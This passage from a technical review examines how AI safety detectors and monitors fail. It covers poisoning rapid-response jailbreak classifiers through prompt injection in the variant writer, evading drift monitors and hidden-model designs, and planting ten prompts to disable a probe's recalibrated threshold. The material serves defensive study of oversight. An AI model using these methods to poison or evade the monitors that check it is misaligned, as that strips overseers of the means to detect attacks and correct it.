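An attacker could also make the detector block harmless requests that mention a particular product. In one test, the poisoned detector blocked 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude, a competing chatbot. The damage was less narrow when the attacker used artificial requests instead of ones resembling the defender's own harmless data, and the rate for Claude rose to 48%.

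Damage that affects only one kind of request is harder to notice. Suppose that 1,000 of the 999,000 harmless daily requests in the first section's hypothetical service mention a certain company. If the detector starts blocking all of them, its overall false-positive rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%. A performance monitor that tracks refusals by subject or customer might catch the change, but one that tracks only the total probably wouldn't.

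Broad damage to the detector would be obvious, but it could still help the attacker. Huang and colleagues point out that an operator facing a flood of false alarms may raise the detector's threshold, which lets more real attacks through.

### Missed attacks

The researchers tested the Omission Attack on 100 plainly harmful requests and on sets of 150 jailbreaks, again with 1% poisoning. With one concept, a common type of request to an AI tool, the detector missed 96% of the harmful requests. It missed 98% when the concept was expressed in different wording that had never appeared in the poisoned data.

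With another concept, a well-known fictional world, the detector missed 87% of the harmful requests and 55% of the jailbreaks from one strategy. An unpoisoned detector missed 6% of the same requests and 0% of the same jailbreaks, so the added material alone was not enough to hide an attack. For the 96% result, the paper shows the unpoisoned rate only in a chart.

Success varied with the concept and the type of attack. With a third concept, a style of writing, the detector missed 73% of the harmful requests, but it caught all the jailbreaks written in code when they used a short version of the concept. It missed 14.7% of jailbreaks when names from the fictional world were crudely inserted, compared with 55% when a language model worked the concept into the text.

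The poisoned detectors would have passed a basic test, because Huang and colleagues trained each one until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of every jailbreak strategy. A detector could recognise the attacks it had just learned and still miss them once the attacker added the concept.

The weakness does not depend entirely on the variant writer. Llama Guard 4 and the far smaller Prompt Guard 2 both still learned the false association when the researchers put the altered texts straight into the training set. A real attacker would need another way to get those texts into it. Without prompt injection, attacks targeting product names produced false-positive rates of only 6% to 9.5%.

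### Two defences and their limits

The first defence is to screen submissions before the variant writer processes them. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to check whether each submission contained instructions aimed at the variant writer. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate was higher, at 24.1%, for submissions that targeted programming requests.

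At the average rate, about two of the 18 planted jailbreaks would get through, leaving six or seven poisoned examples in the training set. The paper doesn't test whether so few would still do damage. An attacker who could submit freely might make up for the jailbreaks that don't get through by planting about 175 instead of 18, although that many would be easier to notice.

The screening model could not reliably repair the poisoned submissions it flagged. It deleted everything in 35% of them and left traces of the injection in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions is simpler, but some of them will be genuine. Losing 3.8% of 300 similar jailbreaks hardly matters, but the detector can't learn from the only known example of a new strategy if that example is discarded.

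The second defence is to use a variant writer trained to resist prompt injection. Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini with one such language model, Meta SecAlign, and repeated the attack on professional law questions. The false-positive rate fell from 98% to 0% because the new variant writer did not follow the hidden instructions.

This test covered only one subject and one kind of damage, and it used fixed, handwritten injections. An attacker who knew about the defence could keep adjusting the injection until it worked, and Huang and colleagues cite several papers in which such attacks succeeded against SecAlign and similar defences. OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

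A third option is to check the variant writer's output and discard anything that isn't harmful. This seems suited to the false-alarm attacks, which pass off harmless text as attacks. Huang and colleagues discuss it but report no test, and warn that a strict filter could remove the variety that makes variants useful. The judge they used to check submissions failed to recognise 10% of clean jailbreaks as harmful, so a filter of similar quality might discard around a tenth of the genuine variants.

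### Can a detector have speed, generalisation and resistance to poisoning?

Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid response systems face a "three-sided security dilemma", in which a system cannot adapt quickly to new threats, generalise well and resist manipulation of its training data all at once. Their experiments show why these goals conflict. Quick adaptation means learning a lot from a few examples, which gives each planted example more influence. Generalisation helps a detector recognise new versions of an attack, but it also let the Omission Attack work with wording the detector had never seen.

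This is evidence of a tension between the three goals, but it doesn't prove that they can't be combined. A proof would have to define the goals precisely and cover every possible design. The experiments cover one design and a few variations, and the SecAlign result is a partial counterexample. An earlier workshop version of *Rapid Poison* (2026) concluded from that result that the vulnerability "is not inevitable across all adaptive guard training pipelines". The later version keeps the result but leaves out that sentence.

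The SecAlign results also omit how well the defended detector blocked new jailbreaks, which would best settle whether all three goals are compatible. The paper does give the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector blocked new jailbreaks as well as the original did, all three goals were compatible in that test, at least against fixed injections.

Huang and colleagues suspect that a specialised variant writer would resist injection better but write worse variants. Older results from Peng and colleagues suggest that a somewhat weaker writer might still work well if it produces plenty of variants. Going from no variants to 1,000 per strategy reduced attack success about ninefold. Moving from the weakest to the strongest variant writer reduced it by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

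Knowing what to look for may be a bigger obstacle to screening submissions than finding the time. By Anthropic's figures, training a new classifier takes less time than evaluating it, and deployment can take days, so there is probably time to screen. A test for false alarms on law questions is easy to write once someone suspects that law is the target, but an attacker can choose from an enormous number of subjects, names and concepts.

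None of these experiments tested a production system. Huang and colleagues describe Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's safeguards, and before publishing they notified the organisations they thought might be affected. Anthropic says it "can use" variants of reported jailbreaks, which it learns about from paid bug reports, hired testers, threat intelligence and its own monitoring. Some of these sources could include text written by outsiders, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it checks that text before training, and it reports no test with poisoned submissions.

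OpenAI describes a different arrangement for the agent in its Atlas browser, in which most of the attacks in its "rapid response loop" come from an automated attacker that the company trained. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate the technique inside the loop. This is a form of update separation, because the system can learn from an attack without training on the attacker's own words. It would offer less protection if a language model wrote the imitations directly from the attacker's text, since instructions hidden in that text could affect that model too. OpenAI also uses these attacks to retrain the agent itself, so poisoned data in the loop could change the protected model as well as the safeguards around it.

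## Does a separate detector notice attacks that performance monitoring misses?

Suppose attackers find a way past the detector at the hypothetical service from the first section, and it goes from catching 900 of the 1,000 daily attacks to catching none. Wrong verdicts rise from 10,090 a day (9,990 false alarms and 100 missed attacks) to 10,990. Over a million requests, the error rate rises from 1.009% to 1.099%, an increase of only 0.09 percentage points.

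Staff who check 1,000 random requests a day would find about ten errors before the failure and eleven after it, but chance alone often shifts that number by three or more. They would have to check about 50,000 requests, which would take 50 days, before the increase was twice the usual chance variation. The number of alarms wouldn't help much either, because it falls from 10,890 to 9,990 a day, which someone could easily mistake for an improvement.

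Measuring the detection rate for attacks separately solves the arithmetic problem, because a fall from 90% to zero would be obvious. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, makes the general point that failures in a small part of the data go unnoticed in global metrics unless engineers track that part. But someone first has to find the missed attacks, and replaying old ones won't reveal the problem if the detector still recognises those and misses only the new version.

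All this assumes the performance monitor counts the detector's mistakes, as it would for a spam filter. If the detector runs alongside another model, the monitor may track only the other model's accuracy.

### When correct answers come late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes how long engineers may wait for labels. Banks wait days or weeks to learn whether a card payment was fraudulent, and hospitals may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right. In regulated firms, where checks before a software release are also slow, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

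Engineers fill the gap with substitutes for accuracy, but attackers can exploit a weakness in each one. The most common is to test whether the inputs have changed. At the hypothetical service, attacks make up 0.1% of requests, so even if every attack changed completely, the overall distribution of inputs would shift by at most 0.1%. A standard statistical test would need nearly four million requests in each of the two samples for a shift that small to be statistically significant.

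Input tests also can't detect a change in which answers are correct for the same inputs. Solozobov added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it with a combination of label-free measures. The measures detected the drift every time the inputs changed, but never when only the relation between inputs and correct answers changed. *What Changed?* (2026) reports the same limit for input-based drift detectors in general. It proposes measuring the two kinds of change separately, so that engineers can see which kind triggered an alarm, but they still can't tell from the alarm whether an attacker was responsible.

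Another substitute estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is 97% confident on average, and its confidence has matched its accuracy in the past, the estimate is 97%. Solozobov points out that this is circular, since drift can break the match between confidence and accuracy, and the estimate then tends to be too high. A well-made attack could inflate the estimate further if the model confidently classifies it as harmless.

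A third approach counts the inputs that the model is unsure about. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists uncertainty-based methods among those commonly used when labels are missing. These methods can detect drift that pushes inputs towards the boundary between two classes, but they can miss attacks that use inputs the model confidently classifies as harmless.

### Drift that a monitor can't see

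An attacker may also be able to exploit how a monitor selects its data. Many drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as the last 24 hours and the 24 hours before that. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that, ignoring random sampling error, a detector that compares two neighbouring windows of equal length misses a change if and only if the data repeat with a period equal to that length.

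For example, an attacker might send all their attacks between 2 and 3 a.m. every night. After two days, both 24-hour windows contain one hour of attacks, so the comparison finds no difference. The comparison could still raise an alarm when the attacks begin, and the attacker would have to know the window length.

Hiding a change from several detectors is harder, because it must escape every one of them. In one test, a repeating change escaped both a detector with two sliding windows and one that compared new data with a fixed set of 100 early samples. Detectors with a fixed set of 150 samples or a growing set caught it easily. Hinder and colleagues caution that these hidden changes may be numerically unstable, so small errors could expose them.

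Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tried to hide from the monitor in a different way. Their attack alters a malware file's features to minimise

classification loss + α × dissimilarity,

where the first term is low when the classifier calls the file harmless, and the second is low when the altered file stays close to the original. The number α sets how much the attacker cares about staying inconspicuous.

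The researchers measured drift by comparing the classifier's outputs for original and altered malware. When changes to each feature were very small, penalising ordinary geometric distance to keep the altered files similar to the originals reduced the population stability index, a common drift score, from 0.0025 to 0.0008. Practitioners often treat 0.2 as a significant shift. A different penalty with the same aim raised the score to 0.0673 instead, and another drift measure flagged the attack.

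Allowing larger changes increased both the attack's success and the drift, so the low scores don't show that an attacker can evade both systems at once. The attacker also had full access to the classifier and changed lists of feature values, which is easier than changing working programs. But the test compared malware only with malware, and in live traffic, harmless files would dilute the drift.

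### Poisoning that leaves accuracy normal

Even an accuracy monitor with immediate, correct labels can detect an attack too late. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on models that keep learning after release. The attack first makes the model fragile while keeping its accuracy near normal, then sharply lowers that accuracy with a single update.

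The method relies on gradients, which give the direction in which a change to the model increases its error fastest. When a model takes a small training step of size β on a batch of data, its loss (a measure of error) on separate test data changes by about

−β × (test gradient · batch gradient).

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker feeds the model altered data that keep its accuracy steady but gradually make this product negative for one chosen batch. Training on that batch then makes the model worse, even if the batch is clean.

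In a simulation with small images in ten classes, accuracy was still 82.09% after 1,000 poisoned updates, but one more update reduced it to 27.66%. A direct attack without that preparation reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Those results come from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and send in their updates. The attacker could change the updates directly. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the largest drops were about 12 percentage points. Both versions assumed the attacker knew the model's current state.

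A separate detector for unusual inputs might not have solved the problem. Pang and colleagues tried four such methods, and the slowly poisoned pictures stood out less than those from an ordinary poisoning attack.

An attacker can also target the drift alarm. In many systems, the alarm triggers retraining, so fake drift can make a model learn a false pattern. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) adds that planted data can contradict a real change and slow the model's adaptation to it. Planted data can also use up the labelling budget, because experts spend time on the false examples even if they recognise every one.

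In one study, researchers changed between 5% and 25% of the labels in twelve data streams and compared five standard drift detectors with a new one. The classifiers still performed acceptably at the lower rates. At higher rates, all five standard detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifier's performance approached random guessing. Performance never fell sharply with the new detector, which limits how much unusual examples can influence its training. But the label changes were random, so this part of the study is better evidence about corrupted labels than about a clever attacker.

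### Hiding half the features

Sethi and Kantardzic designed Predict-Detect to handle adversarial drift. It keeps some useful features out of the model that attackers can test and saves them for a second model whose outputs outsiders can't see.

In the paper's example, a legitimate input has two features, *X1* = 1 and *X2* = 1, and a malicious one has *X1* = 0 and *X2* = 0. If the public classifier uses both features, an attacker who sends enough test inputs can learn that both matter and then send (1, 1), which looks exactly like a legitimate input. No later analysis of these two features can distinguish the attack from normal traffic.

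Now suppose the public classifier uses only *X1*. It accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so testing it can't reveal that *X2* matters. An attacker who sends (1, 0) gets past it, but a hidden classifier that uses *X2* classifies the input as malicious. The difference between the two outputs gives the defender a sign of an attack.

The attacker could still send (1, 1) by luck or by copying a legitimate input. Luck is unlikely when there are many hidden features. Copying is a more serious problem because a copied input has the right hidden features even if the attacker doesn't know which ones they are. The design works best when copying everything would make the attack useless.

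In the full design, the system operates as follows:

1. It ranks all features by how well each one separates legitimate from malicious training examples.
2. It assigns them alternately to a public *prediction model* and a hidden *detection model*, so that both get useful features. Each model receives the whole input but learns from data in which the other's features have a fixed default value.
3. For each request, it sets *Dis* to 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree.
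4. It updates a running average of the disagreement, PD_t = λ·PD_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·Dis.
5. It raises an alarm if this average moves too far from its normal value, which in the main tests meant three standard deviations.
6. People then label a batch of new inputs. If accuracy really has dropped, the system retrains both models on that batch.

The number λ determines how quickly older requests lose weight in the running average. It equals (*N* − 1)/*N*, so with *N* = 500 it is 0.998, and each new request counts for 0.2% of the average. If the disagreement rate suddenly rose from 5% to 40%, the average would reach about 27% after 500 requests.

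Step 6 matters because disagreement doesn't prove an attack. The label check can confirm that accuracy has dropped, but natural drift could cause both the disagreement and the drop.

### How well the hidden model worked

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the design on streams of 20,000 inputs, half legitimate and half malicious. The simulated attacker began testing the public model early and launched the main attack halfway through. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, including the half before the attack. Ranges in the hidden-model column cover two ways of retraining.

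| Dataset | Examples available | No response | Uncertainty monitor | Hidden model | Full labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 500 | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% to 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of humans and bots | 1,886 | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% to 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Phishing websites | 11,055 | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% to 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits (0 and 8) | 1,499 | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% to 92.9% | 95.6% |

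The uncertainty monitor never raised an alarm, but the hidden model triggered one on every dataset, and the system recovered most of the lost accuracy. It needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs, whereas full labelling required a correct label for every input immediately after the prediction.

A second test repeated the cycle five times, with the attacker studying each retrained model before attacking again. On the phishing data, accuracy was 50.7% without a response, 62.4% with the uncertainty monitor, 93.1% to 94.7% with the hidden model and 95.7% with full labelling. This time the uncertainty monitor raised two alarms on the phishing data and two on the digit data, but none on the other two datasets.

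The comparison favours the hidden model because the simulated attacker tried to evade only the uncertainty monitor. The attacker trained a set of models to identify attacks that the public classifier might be unsure about, and discarded those attacks. The results are good evidence that an uncertainty monitor can fail against an attacker who expects it, but they don't show how the hidden model would do against an attacker who was trying to evade it.

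The tests also left out natural drift. Legitimate inputs came from the same pool throughout, so almost any lasting rise in disagreement had to come from the attacker. In real use, shoppers who change their habits in December could cause a similar rise.

Attacks are usually much rarer in practice than in these streams. Suppose the hypothetical service adds a hidden model that normally disagrees with the public model on 4% of harmless requests. If attackers learn to evade the public model completely, but the hidden model still flags 900 of their 1,000 daily attacks, the disagreement rate rises from about 4% to 4.09%. That is as easy to overlook as the original rise in errors.

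The disagreements are still useful for deciding what to label. About one in 1,000 requests chosen at random would be an attack, compared with about 22 in 1,000 chosen from the disagreements. Sethi and Kantardzic found a similar benefit in a stream of artificial data where attacks made up 5% of inputs. After an alarm, they labelled 25 of the next 500 inputs. When they chose at random, 4% of the labelled inputs were malicious, compared with 48% when they chose up to half from the disagreements. The F1 score over the stream rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

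Withholding features can make the public model less accurate. On the phishing data, a model with all the features was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two models with half the features each was 92.1% accurate. On two spam datasets with 499 features each, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The design therefore suits data with many useful features that carry overlapping information.

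Retraining can also leak information. One version of the design reassigns the features after each attack, which usually improves accuracy but moves some hidden features into the public model. An attacker who keeps notes over several cycles might eventually learn about all the hidden features. Keeping the original assignment avoids this, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower on average in the repeated test.

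### Attacking a classifier and a drift detector together

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the attacker must get past both systems. A neural network classifies each file as malware or harmless, and a drift detector ranks files by how unusual they look. An analyst inspects the 500 most unusual files and blocks any malware among them. An attack succeeds only if the classifier calls the malware harmless and the drift detector ranks it low enough to escape inspection.

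This is a lot to inspect. The analyst looked at 8% of the 6,212 Windows files and 12% of the 4,103 Android apps in the monthly collections. Inspecting 8% of requests at the hypothetical service would mean checking 80,000 a day.

The attacker knows 10% of the original training files, uses them to train substitute models, and then calculates one fixed change to apply to every piece of malware. To keep the malware working, the attacker can only increase feature values, and for Windows files can change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

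Larger changes to the malware generally fooled the classifier more often. When the attacker used a substitute classifier, success against the classifier alone rose from 78% to 100% on the Windows files and from 72% to 99% on the Android apps. When a drift detector called CADE was added, making already large changes even larger could reduce the attack's overall success, because the altered malware no longer looked like anything in the training data.

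CADE uses an autoencoder, trained to place files of the same class close together and files of different classes far apart. For each class, it calculates

|*d* − *m*| / (*b* × *m*),

where *d* is the new file's distance from the centre of the class, *m* is the median distance for training files in that class, and *b* is a constant. The lowest result for any class is the file's drift score, so a high score means that the file resembles neither malware nor harmless software. A large change can push malware across the classifier's boundary and also far past the cluster of harmless files, where CADE flags it.

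The attacker can partly avoid this by choosing features better. In some tests on the Android apps, attacks succeeded less often when the attacker changed 100 features instead of 50 from the same pool of 200. Success could rise again when the attacker changed 200 features from a pool of 1,000, so a bigger change is not always easier to detect.

The second drift detector, Transcendent, draws a boundary between the two classes and treats files far from it as typical of their class. The same oversized change that makes a file look unusual under CADE can make it look harmless under Transcendent. Whether a separate detector detects an attack can therefore depend on how it scores files, even among detectors that use the same kind of autoencoder.

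Yang, Lie and Papernot also compared two versions of Transcendent on the Windows files. One drew its boundary using an autoencoder's internal representation, and the other used the last internal layer of a classifier-type network. The second version was much easier to fool. This seems to support model separation, since changes that fool a classifier may also distort any detector that relies on a similar representation of the input. A probe that reads the protected model's internal states could have the same weakness.

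But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The network had the same structure as the malware classifier, and the paper doesn't explicitly state whether it was the deployed classifier or a second network. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) notes that Transcendent normally retrains models on parts of the data instead of using the original classifier.

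The two networks also had different training objectives. Only the autoencoder was trained to keep malware and harmless files far apart, and Yang, Lie and Papernot give this as the reason for the difference in results. A fairer test would compare the deployed classifier's own representation with that of a copy trained separately with the same objective.

The poisoning results were also mixed. The attacker added the fixed change to harmless files and got them into the training data with correct labels, so that the models would learn to associate the change with harmless software. Against the Windows classifier alone, 100 such files were enough to achieve a success rate of up to 100%. With an autoencoder-based drift detector in place, using more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful overall.

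The reason is that an autoencoder has to keep enough detail to rebuild each file, and the space near the centre of the harmless class is limited. As poisoned files accumulate, the autoencoder may move them outwards to keep them distinguishable. In one case, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance between the altered malware and the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. A larger autoencoder didn't show the same increase on the Windows data, so this is a side effect of one design and can't be relied on as a defence.

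Both systems started from the same training data, so none of these experiments tested update separation. The attacker also designed each change either to fool a substitute classifier or to move malware towards the harmless centre of a substitute autoencoder, never both. An attacker who optimised for both at once might do better.

### Attackers who design for the detector

The history of adversarial detection gives good reason to expect a determined attacker to do better. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and found ways to evade them all. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this as the start of a long cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with attacks designed for the particular defence, known as *adaptive attacks*. Researchers later evaluated thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 and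 broke every one.

Language model safeguards have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known defences with methods that included human attackers and automated search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's language model, warns that tests without adaptive attackers can overestimate security. By that standard, the Predict-Detect results are preliminary, because the simulated attacker never adapted to the hidden model.

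Adding a second detector doesn't by itself answer this objection, because an attacker who knows how both work can search for an input that evades both. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading both is still strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one detector, provided the two rely on different mechanisms. Part of the argument is right, since every input that evades both detectors also evades each one. But a defender can't infer from this how much harder the attack becomes, or whether improving one detector would have worked better.

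The benefit depends on how often the detectors fail on the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are unrelated and 10% when they always fail on the same attacks. If each flags a different 1% of harmless requests, using both would double the hypothetical service's false alarms from 9,990 to 19,980 a day.

Secrecy gives a hidden model some protection, but perhaps not for long. An attacker can't test the model directly, because its answers never leave the system, but they may be able to build a substitute. Yang, Lie and Papernot built useful copies of a classifier and an autoencoder with only 10% of the training files. An attacker with similar data could train on every available feature and make an attack look harmless on all of them, without knowing which ones the defender has hidden.

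Sethi and Kantardzic answer the objection differently, arguing that a defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. They expect attackers to defeat the public model eventually. If the system detects an attack quickly and retrains, the attacker has to start studying it again, and each attack brings less benefit for the same effort. This argument is reasonable for spam or phishing, where attackers depend on volume, but less convincing when one successful attack can do serious harm.

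Separation can also help reveal an attack campaign that can't be identified from any single request. Suppose a hidden detector flags 5% of an attacker's test inputs and 1% of harmless requests. Although it misses 95% of the test inputs, an attacker who sends 500 of them from one account would trigger about 25 flags. A harmless customer who sends 500 requests would trigger about five, and would almost never reach 25 by chance.

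This works only if the attacker can't tell which inputs triggered a flag. Blocking each flagged request immediately would give them the feedback they need to adapt, while quietly recording the flags would not. The attacker could also spread the 500 inputs over 100 accounts, with five inputs each. Only about 23% of the accounts would then trigger any flag, and the defender would need another way to connect the accounts.

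## Where should a detector's thresholds and updates come from?

A frozen detector goes out of date, but attackers can poison one that updates on live data. In the Android app test described earlier, a malware detector did much better when retrained on correct labels than when left frozen. Every poisoning attack in the earlier sections relied on a model that kept learning.

How quickly a model becomes outdated depends on its subject. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained classifiers to sort news headlines into 41 categories. On world news, accuracy was 59% after training on the latest month of headlines and 26% after training on the latest twelve months. On travel, accuracy was higher with twelve months of headlines (62%) than with one (52%).

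Sometimes the data alone can't show whether a change is natural drift or poisoning. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied models that learn from one dataset after another, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous version. They prove that if an attacker keeps poisoning a fixed share of the datasets and shifts their average, in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model settles on the right answer. The poisoned shifts can look exactly like legitimate ones, so a penalty strong enough to block them also blocks real change. This is a worst-case result for one family of learning methods.

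The prospects are better if the attacker poisons only a limited number of datasets, however long the learning goes on. A large change in the model is still ambiguous, because the new data may be poisoned or may be correcting earlier poisoning. Hu and Duan therefore compare the last two updates in a way that cancels out the effect of everything before them, and they prove that the model converges with this check.

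### Live traffic, stored examples and expert labels

Operators can take new thresholds and training examples from three places.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Current and plentiful | Mostly unlabelled, with a changing share of attacks | An ordinary account |
| Trusted reference set | Hard to alter from outside | Goes out of date | Write access, or a way to supply examples |
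| Fresh expert labels | Current and usually correct | Slow and expensive | Influence over which inputs the experts see |

The best source depends on what needs updating. A stored set of harmless examples is enough to set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, but learning to recognise a new kind of attack requires examples of that attack, which have to come from outside that set.

Correct labels stop the most direct kind of poisoning. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated the feed of new files that keeps a malware detector current. They disguised malware by adding material from harmless programs, such as extra entries in a program's list of imported functions. When the disguised files were added to the training data labeled "harmless", a poison share of 2.85% cut the detection rate from 94.7% to 86.0%. Performance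 stayed stable when the files were labeled correctly.

But an attacker may be able to do damage with correctly labelled data too. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed an attacker who chooses the inputs but leaves the labelling to an honest annotator. In the linear classifiers they studied, each labelled example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If some honestly labelled inputs push towards the attacker's target, the attacker can reach it quickly by submitting many of them, but if no combination of permitted inputs pushes that way, the attack fails however many the attacker submits.

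The two results are compatible. Dolejš and colleagues designed their files to be mislabeled, so correcting the labels removed the damage. They didn't look for files that would do harm even when labeled correctly.

### When the protected model changes

A detector that reads the protected model's internal states can also go out of date while the traffic stays the same, because a new version of that model changes the detector's inputs. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

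Their detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states and score each prompt. They trained each probe on harmful and harmless prompts and set its threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts would reach it. Then they replaced the language model with an updated public version and kept the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets each, for 18 cases in total. All the models were open-weight and had at most about 9 billion parameters.

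The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions replaced the base version. The hypothetical service from the first section would then have about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000.

The single fall in detection rate is more worrying for security. The probe's rate dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% when Mistral-7B-Instruct moved from version 0.1 to 0.2. One case can't show how common such failures are.

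Most of the damage came from updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one. Eight of nine cases in that part of the study changed by a factor of two or more, compared with three of nine in the other part, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions. The two parts also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

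Engineers who checked the probes with *AUROC*, a common quality measure, would have noticed almost nothing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. Shire and Kim also applied an existing benchmark's test, which classifies a probe as outdated if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70. None of the 18 were classified as outdated.

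### Why a ranking measure misses a shifted threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't register a change that moves all of them together. Take five harmless prompts, five harmful ones and a threshold of 7:

| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | Harmless flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
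| All scores rise by 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.96 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Of the 25 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the harmful prompt scores higher in 24, both before and after each shift, so AUROC stays at 24/25. But after a shift, the same threshold produces either many false alarms or many missed attacks.

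Real updates also widen or narrow the spread of scores. In the second part of the study, Shire and Kim tried to account for the change in the false-positive rate at 63 combinations of update and model layer. Using only the shift in the average score of harmless inputs, they came within a factor of 1.5 for 73% of the combinations. Adding the change in spread raised this to 90.5%.

Ranking measures can miss poisoning for the same reason. In the test where Dolejš and colleagues cut the detection rate to 86.0%, AUROC fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The retrained detector's threshold had risen from 0.597 to 0.794.

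A much better check is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check found 93.6% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while the AUROC test found 1.9% of those cases. The check also correctly cleared 88.6% of the other combinations. So a performance monitor that reports only ranking quality can't replace a direct measurement at the threshold in use.

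### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold with the same stored prompts can fix the problem. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 of them with the updated model and chose a new threshold that 1% of them reached. In the nine cases where they tested this, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This requires no new labels and no change to the probe.

The reset doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. Afterward, the probes detected between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the detection rate was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

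Each threshold reset is also subject to chance. With a 1% target, the true false-positive rate typically lands about 0.3 percentage points above or below the target when the reset uses 1,000 prompts, and about 0.14 points when it uses 5,000.

The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic the detector will see. Shire and Kim took both from the same population, and they cite another study in which the false-positive rate missed its target because the reference set came from a different population. Operators therefore have to refresh a trusted reference set from time to time, and each refresh gives an attacker a chance to add prompts to it.

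### How ten planted prompts can disable a detector

With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the set is clean, ten harmless prompts score at or above it.

Suppose an attacker replaces ten of the stored prompts with harmful ones that score higher than any harmless prompt. The threshold is the tenth-highest stored score, so it now comes from a planted prompt, and no harmless prompt reaches it. Nearly all harmful prompts also fall below it, because the attacker planted the highest-scoring ones. When Shire and Kim did this, the detector flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine cases.

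Planting fewer prompts does partial damage. With five, the threshold sits at the fifth-highest harmless score, and the false-positive rate drops to about 0.5%. This lowered the detection rate by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cases.

The general rule is short. If the set has *n* harmless prompts, the target false-positive rate is *α* and the attacker adds *m* prompts with higher scores, the planted prompts fill every place above the threshold when

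m ≥ α(n + m), or m ≥ αn/(1 − α).

For *n* = 990 and *α* = 1%, *m* is exactly 10. The planted share has to match the target false-positive rate, so a set of 10,000 prompts would take 100 planted ones. A stricter target makes the attack easier, since at 0.1% one planted prompt in 1,000 would be enough. Shire and Kim tested only sets of 1,000, but the number of planted prompts needed for other sizes follows from arithmetic.

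The damage would be easy to misread on a dashboard because false alarms fall to almost zero. Reading the highest-scoring entries before each reset would probably expose openly harmful prompts in a set that should contain none, but it might miss harmless prompts that an attacker chose for their high scores. Shire and Kim also tested harmless prompts of this kind, which had to make up at least as large a share of the set to do the same damage.

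### Calibrating on live traffic

Operators without a stored set could calibrate on recent traffic instead. Suppose the old threshold flagged 15 of the last 1,000 prompts before the update, ten of them harmless and five harmful. After the update, operators would set the new threshold at the score that 15 of 1,000 prompts reach. When 1% of traffic was harmful before and after the update, this method gave false-positive rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

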